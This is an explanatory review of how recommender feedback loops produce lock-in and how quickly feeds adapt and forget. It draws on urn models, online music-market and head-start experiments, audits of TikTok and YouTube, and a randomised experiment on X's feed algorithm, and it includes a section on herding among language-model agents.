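The starting balls act as a prior, which is what the system assumes before any data come in. A strong prior slows lock-in because each draw counts for less. The first red ball raises the red share to 67 percent in the small urn but only to 52 percent in the large one. A strong prior also narrows the range of outcomes. When the urn starts with ten balls of each colour, the final red share usually lands within about 11 percentage points of one half. But a strong prior can still be a bad one. The average final share equals the starting share, so an urn that starts with 18 red balls and 2 black ones ends up 90 percent red on average, even if there was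 no good reason to start with 18.

The urn is path-dependent only in a loose sense, because the exact order of the draws makes no difference. Drawing red, red, black is just as likely as drawing black, red, red, and leaves the same contents. The colours drawn while the urn is nearly empty matter most. The simplest argument for intervening early is that an extra red ball raises the expected final share of red by 17 points if someone adds it before the first draw, but by only half a point once the urn holds 50 balls of each colour.

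Every ball stays in Pólya's urn permanently, which is unrealistic for many recommenders. A system that uses only a user's last 100 actions is closer to an urn that loses its oldest ball whenever it gains a new one. In that urn, each colour's share keeps fluctuating until one colour has disappeared, rather than settling at an intermediate value.

### Stronger and weaker reinforcement

In Pólya's urn, the chance of drawing a colour is proportional to the number of balls of that colour. In a more general urn, a colour with *x* balls has weight *W*(*x*), and its chance of being drawn is its share of the total weight. With *W*(*x*) = *x*^γ, the exponent γ sets the strength of reinforcement. If 60 percent of the balls are red and the rest are blue, the chance of drawing red next is 60 percent at γ = 1, 69 percent at γ = 2 and 55 percent at γ = 0.5.

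When γ is above 1, one colour takes over completely. *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014) gives the general condition: if the sum of 1/*W*(1) + 1/*W*(2) + 1/*W*(3) and so on is finite, then from some point on every draw has the same colour. The proof, by the mathematician Herman Rubin, gives each colour its own clock, and a colour gets a ball each time its clock rings. When a colour has *x* balls, its next ring takes an average time of 1/*W*(*x*). If these average times add up to a finite total, each colour on its own would collect infinitely many balls in a finite time, and once one colour has done so, the other gets no more. At γ = 2, starting from one ball of each colour, there is a 54 percent chance that every later draw has the same colour as the first.

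When γ is below 1, the shares slowly even out. At γ = 0.5, the number of balls has to quadruple for a small lead in share to halve.

Shares also even out if each draw adds a few balls of the other colour, as in an urn that Bernard Friedman studied in 1949. This holds even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and only one of the other, which Pemantle notes many people find counterintuitive. However, evening out can take a very long time. With nine balls of the drawn colour and one of the other, the number of draws must grow 32-fold to halve a lead. With 1,000 to one, it must grow by a factor of about 10¹⁵⁰. Similarly, a recommender that explores very little may in theory escape an unlucky start, but not within the life of the product.

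### Why researchers need parallel histories

A record of past choices can't show whether reinforcement produced them. *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity* (Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt, 2025) compares Pólya's urn with a process that has no feedback. That process picks a number *p* at random between 0 and 1, and each draw is then red with probability *p*. Any given sequence of draws is equally likely under both processes, so no statistical test can tell them apart. A viewing log in which cooking settles at 70 percent could therefore reflect a fixed taste for cooking or early chance views that were then reinforced. The paper proves that a wide class of models based on fixed personal differences, including an influential model of scientists' citation counts, have a statistically indistinguishable reinforcement model.

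Experiments get round this problem by running the same history several times, or by giving randomly chosen items a head start. In the best-known example, *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006), 14,341 participants in an online music market could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants in one "independent" world saw nothing about other people's choices. Those in eight "social influence" worlds saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. All counts started at zero and the worlds had no contact with each other, so each was a separate run of the same history.

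Salganik and colleagues ran this experiment twice. The first time, songs appeared in random order in a grid. The second time, the influence worlds listed them from most to least downloaded, making the list a very simple recommender that updated after every download. In both experiments, popular songs took a larger share of downloads in every influence world than in the independent world, and a song's share varied more between influence worlds than between random halves of the independent world. Both effects were larger with the sorted list. If we measure a song's quality by its share in the independent world, the best songs rarely did badly in the influence worlds and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could end up almost anywhere in the rankings.

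### How far the crowds corrected themselves

These results show that luck affected success, but not that its effect would have lasted. van de Rijt (2019) states in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* that lock-in on a worse option requires each new participant to choose it with a probability at least equal to the share of past participants who chose it. Suppose only 15 percent of people would choose option A on their own, but by accident 95 percent of the first participants did. If the next people go halfway between their own taste and the crowd's, 55 percent of them choose A. That is still a majority, but it lowers A's overall share, so the people after them feel less pressure to choose A, and it eventually loses its lead. Pólya's urn just meets the requirement for lock-in, because the probability always equals the past share.

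Van de Rijt split each music world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and found that popularity matched quality more closely in the later half in 15 of the 16 worlds. The average rank correlation between popularity and quality rose from 0.63 to 0.78 with the random grid and from 0.57 to 0.66 with the sorted list. Samples of the same size from the independent world reached 0.79 and 0.75, respectively, so correction was nearly complete with the grid but less so with the sorted list. Van de Rijt suggests that early participants, faced with 48 unknown songs, missed many of the best ones, while later participants could find them using the download counts, even though those counts had also spread early mistakes.

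Salganik and Watts ran a harsher test in 2008. After a start-up period in two further worlds, they reversed the ranking, so that the most popular song appeared at the bottom with the lowest count and the least popular at the top with the highest. This gave the worse song the lead in 20 of the 24 pairs whose counts they swapped. The false counts attracted downloads, but in van de Rijt's reanalysis the better song gained on the worse one in all 20 pairs. Among the second half of participants after the swap, the song moved from first place to last got more downloads than the one that replaced it at the top, by 75 to 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in the other. The experiment ended before the overall counts had fully recovered.

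Van de Rijt then ran an experiment long enough to see how such a recovery ends. Its 5,068 participants chose between two options on each of seven questions, about subjects such as wallpaper, music and fictional election candidates. Without social information, 31 to 41 percent of people chose the less popular option. Van de Rijt gave that option a false initial lead of about 93 percent, and roughly half of the first 100 participants chose it. Fewer did as the lead shrank, and the other option ended up ahead on all seven questions.

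Self-correction requires that people can still see the better option. In another condition, with about 550 participants, van de Rijt showed each person only the options that two randomly selected earlier participants had chosen. If those two had agreed, the software recorded the same choice again automatically. When a fraction *x* of past choices favours the worse option, only 2*x*(1 − *x*) of the participants get a choice at all, which is 13 percent at *x* = 0.93. If a fraction *q* of these choose the worse option, its share among new choices exceeds its past share by

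$$x^2 + 2x(1-x)q - x = x(1-x)(2q-1)$$

The worse option therefore becomes more common whenever *q* is above one half, even if few people would have chosen it on their own. This happened on two of the seven questions, where 54 and 55 percent of those with a choice picked the worse option. On the other five, the better option was becoming more common, but it had started at a very low level.

Popularity seems to have worked through exposure in the music market too. In *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) found that download counts affected which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. This makes the results less reassuring for recommender feeds than they first appear, because listeners could always scroll down to the last song, whereas a feed also controls what people see. A feed can therefore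 create the conditions under which van de Rijt found lock-in.

### One early vote or donation

Other researchers have given random items a small head start on live websites. In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) did this for five months on a news site similar to Reddit, where users vote comments up or down. They randomly gave each of 101,281 new comments one false up-vote, one false down-vote or no false vote. According to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment* (2013), the next person to view a falsely up-voted comment was 32 percent more likely to vote it up than if it had received no false vote. Its final score was 25 percent higher on average.

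The false down-votes had no lasting effect on average. They attracted further down-votes, but they prompted even more users to vote the comment up, apparently to correct an injustice. The strength of this loop therefore depends on whether the first vote is up or down. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, adds that the false votes changed how people voted and didn't merely attract a different kind of voter. The effect also varied by subject: up-votes snowballed under politics, business, and culture and society, but not under economics, IT or general news. Duncan Watts, who worked on the music experiments, wondered whether the asymmetry came from a generally positive mood on this site.

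Van de Rijt, Kang, Restivo and Patil tested larger head starts on four websites in 2014. Their results were strongest on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter (quoted in Healy, 2014, *Success breeds success up to a point*). They chose 200 projects with no donations and gave money to a random half. Of the projects they funded, 70 percent attracted other donors, compared with 39 percent of the rest, and the average number of later donations was 2.49, compared with 1.11. The State University of New York reports that on the review site Epinions, 90 percent of reviews given a random endorsement earned a "very helpful" rating from others within two weeks, compared with 77 percent of those without one. Among 521 highly active Wikipedia editors, 40 percent of those given an unearned award later received another, compared with 31 percent of the others.

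Larger head starts brought diminishing returns. In a second Kickstarter test, 32 percent of projects with no initial donor attracted further donations, compared with 74 percent of those with one and 87 percent of those with four. Projects with four initial donors received 1.91 times as many later donations as those with one, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the general urn, a fourfold lead would double the chance of being chosen at γ = 0.5, so a ratio of 1.91 suggests that reinforcement is weaker than proportional. The head starts also did not detectably change how many projects reached their funding goal.

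Petitions on Change.org showed the weakest effect. Those given twelve extra signatures went on to average 2.32 more, compared with 1.74 for those without the extra signatures, a difference that could have been chance. van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016), in *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*, repeated the test with 400 petitions of their own on economic inequality, each of which received 5, 23, 41 or 59 initial signatures. They found a significant effect among people who signed only one of the petitions, but it took about 150 initial signatures to produce one more, which is too weak an effect to create a bandwagon. However, they had kept the numbers too low for any petition to reach the site's "Popular" list, so they measured only the effect of seeing a larger number, without the extra exposure that popular petitions normally get.

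### Cascades among language models

The newest music experiment tested language models instead of users. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, October 2026) covers 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 48 newly generated songs. Each agent was a copy of one model with an assigned age, gender, country and taste in music. It chose four songs by title, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend to others. Each model had one independent world of 1,440 agents and 16 influence worlds of 720 agents each, for a total of 168,480 agents across all models. Half of the influence worlds listed titles in random order, and the other half sorted them by recommendations.

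Others' choices influenced the models more than they had influenced people in the original market. Hashemi and colleagues measured how far the songs' shares in the influence worlds diverged from those in the independent world. The average divergence was about nine times the human figure with random order and four times with sorted lists. With sorted lists, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than its independent appeal did in all 13 populations. With random order, they did so in 12. Among humans, early choices were the better predictor only with sorted lists.

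Human and model populations differed most clearly in self-correction. Human populations moved towards the songs' independent appeal in 15 of 16 worlds. Under the same test, model populations moved towards it in some worlds and away from it in others, and with sorted lists the average change was close to zero. More capable models herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level of divergence with sorted lists, but models that herded less did not reliably self-correct.

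The comparison with people is rough, because the human participants listened to different songs, chose how many to try and downloaded songs instead of recommending them. Each population consisted of copies of a single model, so the results may not carry over to mixed groups. Exposure mattered, as it did in the human experiments. When Hashemi and colleagues let each agent read the lyrics of 12 songs instead of four, the worlds diverged less from independent judgement and from one another.

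## How quickly recommender feeds adapt to a user and forget

In the music experiments, everyone in a world saw the same download counts. A personalised feed keeps a separate record for each user, so one person's behaviour is enough to change it. TikTok's feed can fill with videos on a new topic within minutes if the user signals strong interest. With weaker signals this can take days, and for some topics it hardly happens. Researchers know less about how long a feed keeps showing content on a topic after the user loses interest.

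One of the two main ways outsiders can measure how quickly a feed adapts and forgets is a sock-puppet audit, in which they control the accounts themselves and can run experiments. They can give two accounts the same history, change one thing about one of them and compare the feeds. With enough pairs to average out chance, a systematic difference must come from the system's response to that change. However, these accounts can behave unrealistically. A bot that watches every cooking video to the end and skips everything else is more consistent than a person, so a feed may adapt to it unusually fast. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes accounts that follow fixed rules as "flat" and uses AI agents to control its accounts instead.

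The other method is data donation. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to a copy of the records a platform holds about them, and some people give theirs to researchers. These records cover months of natural behaviour, but researchers didn't assign that behaviour at random, so they can't tell from the records which action changed the feed.

### How fast TikTok picks up an interest

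In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 accounts on TikTok's website through proxy servers in the United States. They gave each account an interest in the flat-earth theory, vaccination, climate change or US politics. Sixty-four accounts took one side of their topic, and the other four followed both sides of US politics.

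On the first day, the one-sided accounts searched for their topic and watched 25 matching videos to the end, liking and bookmarking each one. Half of these accounts had first done the same with 25 cooking videos, as a neutral comparison. After a day's wait, all 64 accounts scrolled through the For You feed for up to about an hour a day over 15 days. A language model, GPT-4.1, classified each video by whether its description and audio transcript matched the account's topic and stance. The accounts watched, liked and bookmarked the matches and skipped everything else after a second or two. They also treated every cooking video as a match, even if they had not started with cooking.

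For accounts that started with interests in both cooking and a polarising topic, matching videos quickly rose to about 70 percent of the feed. Nearly all of these videos were about cooking, although the accounts had watched equal numbers on both subjects. Watching another 25 videos on the polarising topic after the third day made hardly any difference.

The accounts that started with only a polarising topic had very different feeds, depending on the topic:

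| Topic | On-topic videos in 15 days, eight accounts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 | Cooking took over |
| Vaccination | 126 | A few on-topic videos at first, then cooking |
| Flat earth | 735 | On-topic videos increased, but cooking dominated after five days |
| US politics | 5,117 | Politics stayed ahead of cooking throughout |

In the US politics accounts, matching videos rose rapidly after the first day to between 60 and 80 percent of the feed. Cooking made up about a quarter of all videos, and the balance between the two subjects then stayed stable. Towards the end of the third and sixth days, the share of matching videos dropped to about 20 percent, roughly where it had started, and then recovered. Pecher and colleagues interpret these drops as bursts of exploration. Someone who checked the feed only on the third evening might have concluded that TikTok was no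 longer adapting to the user's interest.

Cooking videos took over the other feeds through a reinforcing loop. TikTok occasionally showed a cooking video, the bot simulating the user engaged with it, and TikTok showed more. The vaccination and climate accounts had few chances to engage with their original topics because TikTok seldom showed them. Popularity alone doesn't explain this, since Pecher and colleagues found that the leading hashtags on vaccines and on US politics had been used a similar number of times. TikTok may have held back topics that attract misinformation. The researchers had already found that its search function often blocked queries about climate change. But they could not see the ranking rules, so they could not tell whether TikTok was deliberately suppressing these topics or lacked suitable videos.

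In accounts that had watched 25 cooking videos at the outset, cooking dominated the feed almost immediately. In the vaccination accounts that had not, cooking passed half of the feed only towards the end of the 15 days, even though they responded positively to every cooking video they were shown. Early viewing therefore sped up the change by many days, at least for a popular subject that the system would recommend.

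Baumann and colleagues found that TikTok typically reinforced a bot's interests most strongly within the first 200 videos, and that variety declined more slowly after that. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (Xue, Corso and colleagues, 2025) cites a median of about 90 videos a day for real users, so 200 videos would take the median user a little over two days.

Some investigators have recorded much faster changes. The Wall Street Journal found in 2021 that TikTok could work out a new user's interests in under two hours (Tubefilter, 2026). In 2023, Amnesty International researchers set up accounts that imitated 13-year-olds and rewatched the mental health videos that TikTok suggested. Within 3 to 20 minutes, such videos made up more than half of the feed (*TikTok Fails to Address Risks to Children and Young People's Mental Health*, 2025). Rewatching is a strong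 signal, however, and few users would give it so consistently.

A shorter time doesn't always mean a faster change, because investigators measure different events. Faisal (2026), in an article for the news site Paktechstan, reports on a test by a campaign group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate. Its six accounts showed an interest in appearance and fitness, and were shown self-harm content within five minutes. The time until a first video appears gives little indication of how much of the feed has changed. The evidence on age is mixed. Xue and colleagues cite a comparison of TikTok, YouTube and Instagram in which accounts registered to 13-year-olds were shown harmful content sooner than older users' accounts were. Pecher and colleagues report an audit of TikTok in which young people's and adults' accounts did not differ in their exposure to harmful content.

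### How much of a real user's feed is personal

A recommender can easily adapt to a bot with one or two broad interests. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) studied real users instead, using 347 donated histories. It analysed the first 1,000 recorded videos of each of the 220 donors who had that many. It counted a video as personalised if the video was linked to something the user had done, for example if it shared a hashtag with one of the previous 50 videos that the user had liked or watched to the end.

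A little over half of the videos met this test, but some did so by chance, since many unrelated videos carry the same popular hashtags. When the researchers shuffled videos between users, about 20 percent still passed. Allowing for these matches, they estimate that TikTok draws on a user's known interests for 30 to 50 percent of recommendations. This is well below the 70 to 80 percent in some of the bots' feeds, but the figures measure different things, because GPT-4.1 could identify a cooking video from its description or sound, while the hashtag test misses relevant videos that lack matching hashtags.

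The personalised share rose over roughly the first 100 videos, then levelled off. Part of the rise comes from the method, because a user's first recorded video has no earlier videos to match and the 50-video window takes time to fill. The 100 videos are therefore not a direct measure of TikTok's learning time. Vombatkere and colleagues also found that the quarter of users with the most personalised feeds liked 14 percent of their videos, compared with 3 percent in the least personalised quarter. Liking may make a feed more personal, but the test would show some difference even if it didn't, because it counts links to liked videos.

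Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Counting How the Seconds Count*, studied what a feed shows immediately after a user likes a video. Their 100 data donors saw an average of 332 videos a day. The researchers used an AI model to convert each video's images and sound into a list of numbers, which let them measure how similar any two videos were in content. If a like affects the feed immediately, the videos after it should be more similar to the liked video than the videos before it.

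The 10 videos shown after a like were slightly further from the liked video than the 10 shown before it, by an average of 4.6 units. For scale, two gaming videos in the paper are 28 units apart, and a gaming video and a concert video are about 57 apart. The difference shrank to 0.78 units when comparing 50 videos before and after the like, and to 0.35 with 100, but the later videos were still further away. Sharing a video had a similar result. Masood and colleagues conclude that recommendations don't reflect actions the user has just performed.

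This conclusion goes further than the data allow. The researchers suggest that people may be more likely to like a video after a run of similar ones. Such a run would tend to end soon whether or not the user liked anything, so even if a like brought in some similar videos, the videos after it could still be less similar to the liked one than the videos before it. Separating these effects would require two otherwise identical accounts, only one of which likes the video. The result also conflicts less with the bot audits than it first appears to, because 25 liked videos are almost the whole history of a new account, while one more like adds very little for someone who has watched tens of thousands.

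The same histories show that a feed can be narrow on a given day but broad over several months. Masood and colleagues sorted the videos into 100 clusters of similar content. On a typical day, a donor spent about half of their viewing time on just five clusters, but about four of those five were different the next day. Over roughly six months, the median donor's top five clusters took up 21 percent of viewing time. Some of this turnover may reflect how the videos were sorted, since the clusters capture format as well as subject, and one consists of people talking into microphones. Even so, someone who audits a feed for only one day could easily mistake a temporary narrowing for a lasting one.

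### How quickly the findings go out of date

*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* repeated two earlier audits in January and February 2025, one by Vombatkere and colleagues and a 2022 one by Boeker and Urman. It used pairs of bots. In each pair, one bot followed certain accounts, liked certain videos or watched them for longer, and the other served as a control.

Boeker and Urman had found that following an account changed the feed most. In the replication, watching had the strongest effect, especially when a bot played a video four times, which may help explain why Amnesty's rewatching worked so fast. Feeds also varied more between bots that behaved identically, with a hashtag similarity of only 10 percent, compared with 35 percent in the original audit. With so much variation, comparing one bot with one control can easily mislead.

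The replication also raised the possibility that TikTok's recommender never received the bots' likes and follows. When bots liked videos on their chosen subjects, the share of such videos fell at first and began to rise only after about 1,000 videos, which looked like a long period of exploration. But when the researchers requested the bots' records from TikTok, the likes and follows were missing for most accounts. They were also missing for ordinary accounts that people used only through the website. Pecher and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the replication, also used the website in their later audit, so watch time may have driven most of the changes they observed.

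Some differences between the old and new results may come from the method, since changing the similarity measure alone changed the findings. The new results agreed reasonably well with one earlier finding. For bots that had interests, about 36 percent of videos matched those interests, near the bottom of Vombatkere and colleagues' range of 30 to 50 percent.

Political results are especially likely to become outdated. Pecher and colleagues cite an audit from the 2024 US presidential race in which TikTok's recommendations leaned towards Republican content. In January 2026, the four accounts in their own study that followed both sides received mostly videos opposing the political right. On a scale from 1 (all videos supporting the right) to −1 (all opposing it), these feeds started at about −0.7 and moved only to −0.8 over nine days. Most of the imbalance was therefore present from the start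 and may have reflected that month's news.

There is much less evidence on Instagram Reels. *Catching Dark Signals in Algorithms* (2025) draws on an audit with 396 profiles across Instagram, YouTube and TikTok, but its sample contains only 721 Reels, versus 2,658 TikTok videos. The auditors collected recommendations at only three points in April and May 2023, too few to show how a feed changes from one video to the next.

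### How long a feed remembers

A feed that learns quickly may also forget quickly, but testing this requires knowing what it would have shown if the user had not changed. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) used pairs of bots to replay the YouTube viewing histories of real people from a panel of 87,988 Americans. Both bots first watched the same 30 videos from the history of someone who watched a lot of far-right content. One bot then continued with that person's history, while the other switched to the history of someone who watched mostly moderate content. Because both had watched the same videos until the switch, the difference between their later recommendations measured how fast the system responded to the change.

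Within about 30 videos of the switch, the suggestions in the sidebar, which appears next to the video being played, were indistinguishable from those for a moderate viewer. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos. The homepage also became neutral on average after about 30 videos, but a small share of far-right recommendations remained until the end of the test, 90 videos after the switch.

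Hosseinmardi and colleagues then compared bots that had watched 30 far-right videos before switching with bots that had watched 120. The longer history made no difference to how fast the sidebar recommendations adjusted to the switch. On the homepage, however, recommendations after the longer history were still more partisan 90 videos after the switch, and they kept drifting towards the centre until the test ended 120 videos after it. This would make sense if the sidebar relies mainly on the current video and the last few, while the homepage draws on a longer record, although the experiment could not show how either works internally.

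Converting these numbers into days is risky because the researchers compressed several months of viewing into two or three days to make the experiment feasible. If YouTube updates part of a user's profile once a day, that part updated only two or three times during the experiment. At a normal viewing pace, the homepage might then forget after fewer videos, though over more days. The bots also ran in early 2023 and only on desktop computers.

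They also switched to new content, which gave the system a new interest to replace the old one. A user who only skips unwanted videos gives it much weaker evidence. Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025), in *AutoLike*, tested this on TikTok's Android app. Their accounts liked videos on a chosen subject and skipped the rest until at least four of the last ten videos matched, which took 100 videos or more. By about the hundredth video, an account that liked pets had seen three times as many pet videos as a control account, and one that liked sports had seen twice as many sports videos. The accounts then skipped the next 50 videos, whatever they showed, but TikTok kept serving both subjects at the same rate.

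When the mental health account stopped liking sad videos about mental health, it had received twice as many of them as the control. After it skipped the next 50 videos, the ratio had risen to three. Le and colleagues ran only one account per subject, so chance may explain some of this result, and 50 videos is little more than half a day of typical use. Still, 50 skips on TikTok did not have the effect that watching 30 videos on a new subject had on YouTube's sidebar. No audit has run both tests on the same platform, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the user's behaviour.

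Donated histories also suggest that how quickly a feed forgets depends on the subject. A Washington Post analysis of nearly 900 US users' histories, republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), found that mental health videos were easier to trigger than videos on many other subjects and harder to get rid of. TikTok videos had helped one 35-year-old user recognise her ADHD, but she kept receiving videos about it even though she scrolled past them. Mental health is harder for a feed to forget than cooking because someone who no longer wants such videos may still pause on them, and the system can treat the pause as interest.

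### Whether recommendations lead towards extremes

A feed that adapts quickly could also offer more extreme videos than the user would have chosen. Hosseinmardi and colleagues tested this in a larger experiment with the histories of 125 people, 93 of whom watched far-right content. Four bots replayed the first 60 videos of each history. One then watched the next 60 videos the person had actually chosen. The other three followed YouTube's suggestions instead: one took the top video in the sidebar, one a random video from the sidebar and one a random video from the homepage.

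On average, the bots that followed the recommendations watched less partisan content than the bot that copied the person. The difference was small for people who watched centrist news and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. It also grew after a burst of three or four far-right videos, when an overreacting system would have recommended more of them. The researchers conclude that viewing mostly reflected people's own preferences and that recommendations, if anything, moderated it. They limit this conclusion to the period after 2019, when YouTube changed its system to reduce borderline content and misinformation.

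YouTube's short-video feed seems to drop political subjects even sooner. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (Cakmak, Agarwal and Poudel, 2025) started from videos about the South China Sea dispute and Taiwan's election and followed the chain of recommendations. Relevance dropped sharply after the first recommendation, and watching each video for longer made the drift more sustained. These results agree with those for climate and vaccine videos on TikTok, but TikTok's feed can also sustain an interest in US politics for two weeks.

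The moderating effect is an average over a small number of histories. It comes from comparing blindly following the recommendations with the choices of people who had already been using YouTube. If earlier recommendations had shaped those people's tastes, the result would appear in the experiment as their own preference.

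## How quickly feeds change people and whether the change reverses

Audits with bots measure only how feeds respond to users. To measure how users respond to feeds, researchers randomly assign real people to different feeds and survey them afterwards. In an experiment on the social network X, switching users to the algorithmic feed for seven weeks moved them slightly to the right on current political issues, but switching other users off it for seven weeks did not move them back. A feed's influence may therefore be easier to start than to undo, although no one in the experiment was switched both on and off.

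### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran this experiment in the summer of 2023 and reported it in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). At the time, X users could choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed, the default, reordered these posts, hid some and added posts from accounts they did not follow.

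The researchers recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the surveys before and after, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed and 3,759 the algorithmic one, so the study amounted to two experiments. The researchers switched the algorithm on for about half of the first group and off for about half of the second.

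Switching the algorithm on shifted an index of views on policy and current news by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. That would move someone from the middle of the range of opinion to a position more conservative than about 55 percent of people. Switching the algorithm off changed the index by 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither switch significantly affected partisanship (which party people identify with) or affective polarisation (the gap between their feelings towards the two parties).

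The averages at the end of the experiment show how the four groups compare:

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Calls the investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Has no positive view of Ukraine's president, Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
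| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

After seven weeks, the people who had switched to the algorithmic feed held views similar to those of people who had been using it all along. If this is not a coincidence, most of the change happens within weeks and then stops. A runaway loop would keep pushing long-term users further. But the long-term users had not been randomly assigned to the algorithmic feed, so they may have held these views anyway. The researchers surveyed people only at the start and the end, so the change could have taken anywhere from two days to the full seven weeks.

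The shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to test this reliably. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), a summary from one of the universities involved, suggests that opinions on current issues can change faster than political identity, which may take much longer than a few weeks to change.

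### The accounts that remain

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm introduces users to new accounts, and they follow some of them. After the algorithm is turned off, those accounts keep appearing in the chronological feed because users still follow them.

To see what the algorithm promoted, the researchers asked participants to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each feed. The algorithmic feed contained about 20 percent more conservative posts than the chronological one, 27 percent more posts from political activists and 58 percent fewer from news organisations. Among the 556 users who started on the chronological feed and whose follow lists the researchers could examine, switching the algorithm on raised the share following a conservative account by 3.7 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.5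 to 7.0), so the true effect could be very small.

The most direct evidence for the mechanism comes from the chronological feeds that the extension saved at the end of the experiment. In these feeds, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had spent seven weeks on the algorithm than for people who had never switched to it. If they had gone back to the chronological feed that day, they would still have seen more conservative content than before. This comparison doesn't measure what they would go on to believe. The experiment also can't separate the influence of the newly followed accounts from that of the posts the algorithm inserted.

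*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates a switch to a chronological feed and shows that it may change little. The simulated users could see only the leading accounts they had already retweeted, so switching off the algorithm just spread their attention more evenly among those accounts.

Much of the initial push on X did not depend on the individual user. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, which ran 1,120 synthetic accounts on X in 2024, found that the algorithm increased right-leaning content for users of all political types. Gauthier and colleagues likewise found that it raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4 to 9.3 percent for Democrats and from 52.4 to 54.2 percent for everyone else. In the simple model of a loop, this push corresponds to the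 outside influence *b*, which adds to the deviation in every cycle, rather than to the gain *G*. A feedback loop begins when the user follows a suggested account, which changes their later feed. Posts from activists were more personalised, since the algorithm mostly promoted activists from the user's own side.

### Would the change outlast the algorithm?

The asymmetry is probably not due to chance. If switching off fully reversed the effect of switching on, the two effects would add up to zero. They add up to 0.14 standard deviations, and by a rough calculation from the published figures, that is nearly three standard errors from zero. For following conservative accounts, the same calculation gives only about two standard errors.

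A bigger problem is that the two effects were measured in different people. Chronological users had rejected X's default feed. They were slightly older than algorithmic users, more often had a college degree (63 percent versus 56) and used X more for hard news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to match the other on such characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. But they acknowledge that reweighting can't correct for traits they didn't measure, such as a desire for control. Perhaps people who avoid the algorithm are unusually sensitive to what it shows them, while its regular users were never much affected. If so, switching it off would have no effect on them because there was nothing to reverse.

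The two switches also did not have exactly opposite effects on the feed. Switching on raised the share of conservative posts and cut posts from liberal news outlets. Switching off left the conservative share roughly where it was, reduced posts from liberal activists and brought back news from both sides. This difference fits with people keeping the accounts they followed, but it could also arise because the two groups followed different accounts to begin with.

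If the algorithm had once influenced its regular users, seven weeks may have been too short for the effect to fade. Suppose it had originally moved them by the same 0.12 standard deviations. The confidence interval for switching the algorithm off allows for up to about a fifth of that shift to have disappeared during the experiment. At that rate, half would be gone after four or five months. Under this assumption, the data rule out a quick reversal but not a slow one.

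A press summary from Nature Asia (2026) goes further, stating that the effects "endure even after algorithmic curation is removed". To test this, researchers would need to switch the algorithm on for a random group of users with chronological feeds, switch it off again for half of them, and keep surveying both halves.

### Removing the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram

Earlier experiments had tested only the removal of algorithmic feeds. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved a random group of users to chronological feeds for three months during the 2020 US election campaign. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). Those on chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms and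 saw more political content, including more from untrustworthy sources, but their issue polarisation, affective polarisation and political knowledge did not change significantly.

In a second experiment, Guess and others removed all reshared posts from the feeds of a random subset of about 23,000 Facebook users for three months. Political attitudes again did not detectably change, but these users knew less about the news. They had lost many posts from unreliable sources, but even more from reliable ones.

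In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested whether seeing posts from like-minded sources polarises people. In an experiment with 23,377 users, they lowered the ranking of posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics in the treated group's feeds. These sources supplied 54 percent of what the control group saw and 36 percent of what the treated group saw. Surveys between six weeks and three months into the treatment found no measurable effect on any of eight main attitude measures, including affective polarisation and ideological extremity. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

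Users' behavior partly offset this intervention. They saw fewer like-minded posts but were more likely to click, like, comment on or reshare the ones that remained. A recommender that counted this as growing interest would tend to bring the removed content back.

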